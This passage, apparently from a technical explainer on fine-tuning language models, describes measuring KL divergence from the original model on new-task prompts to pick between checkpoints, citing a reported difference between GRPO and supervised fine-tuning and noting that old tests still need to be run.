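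The new-task divergence is most useful for choosing between training runs. A developer already has the prompts, needs no labels and can measure it at every checkpoint. If two versions of the same model are equally accurate on the new task, the one that has moved much less from the original is the better first choice, particularly when the difference is as large as Chen and colleagues found between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. The developer still has to run the old tests, because no published curve converts KL divergence into points lost for a different model or task.
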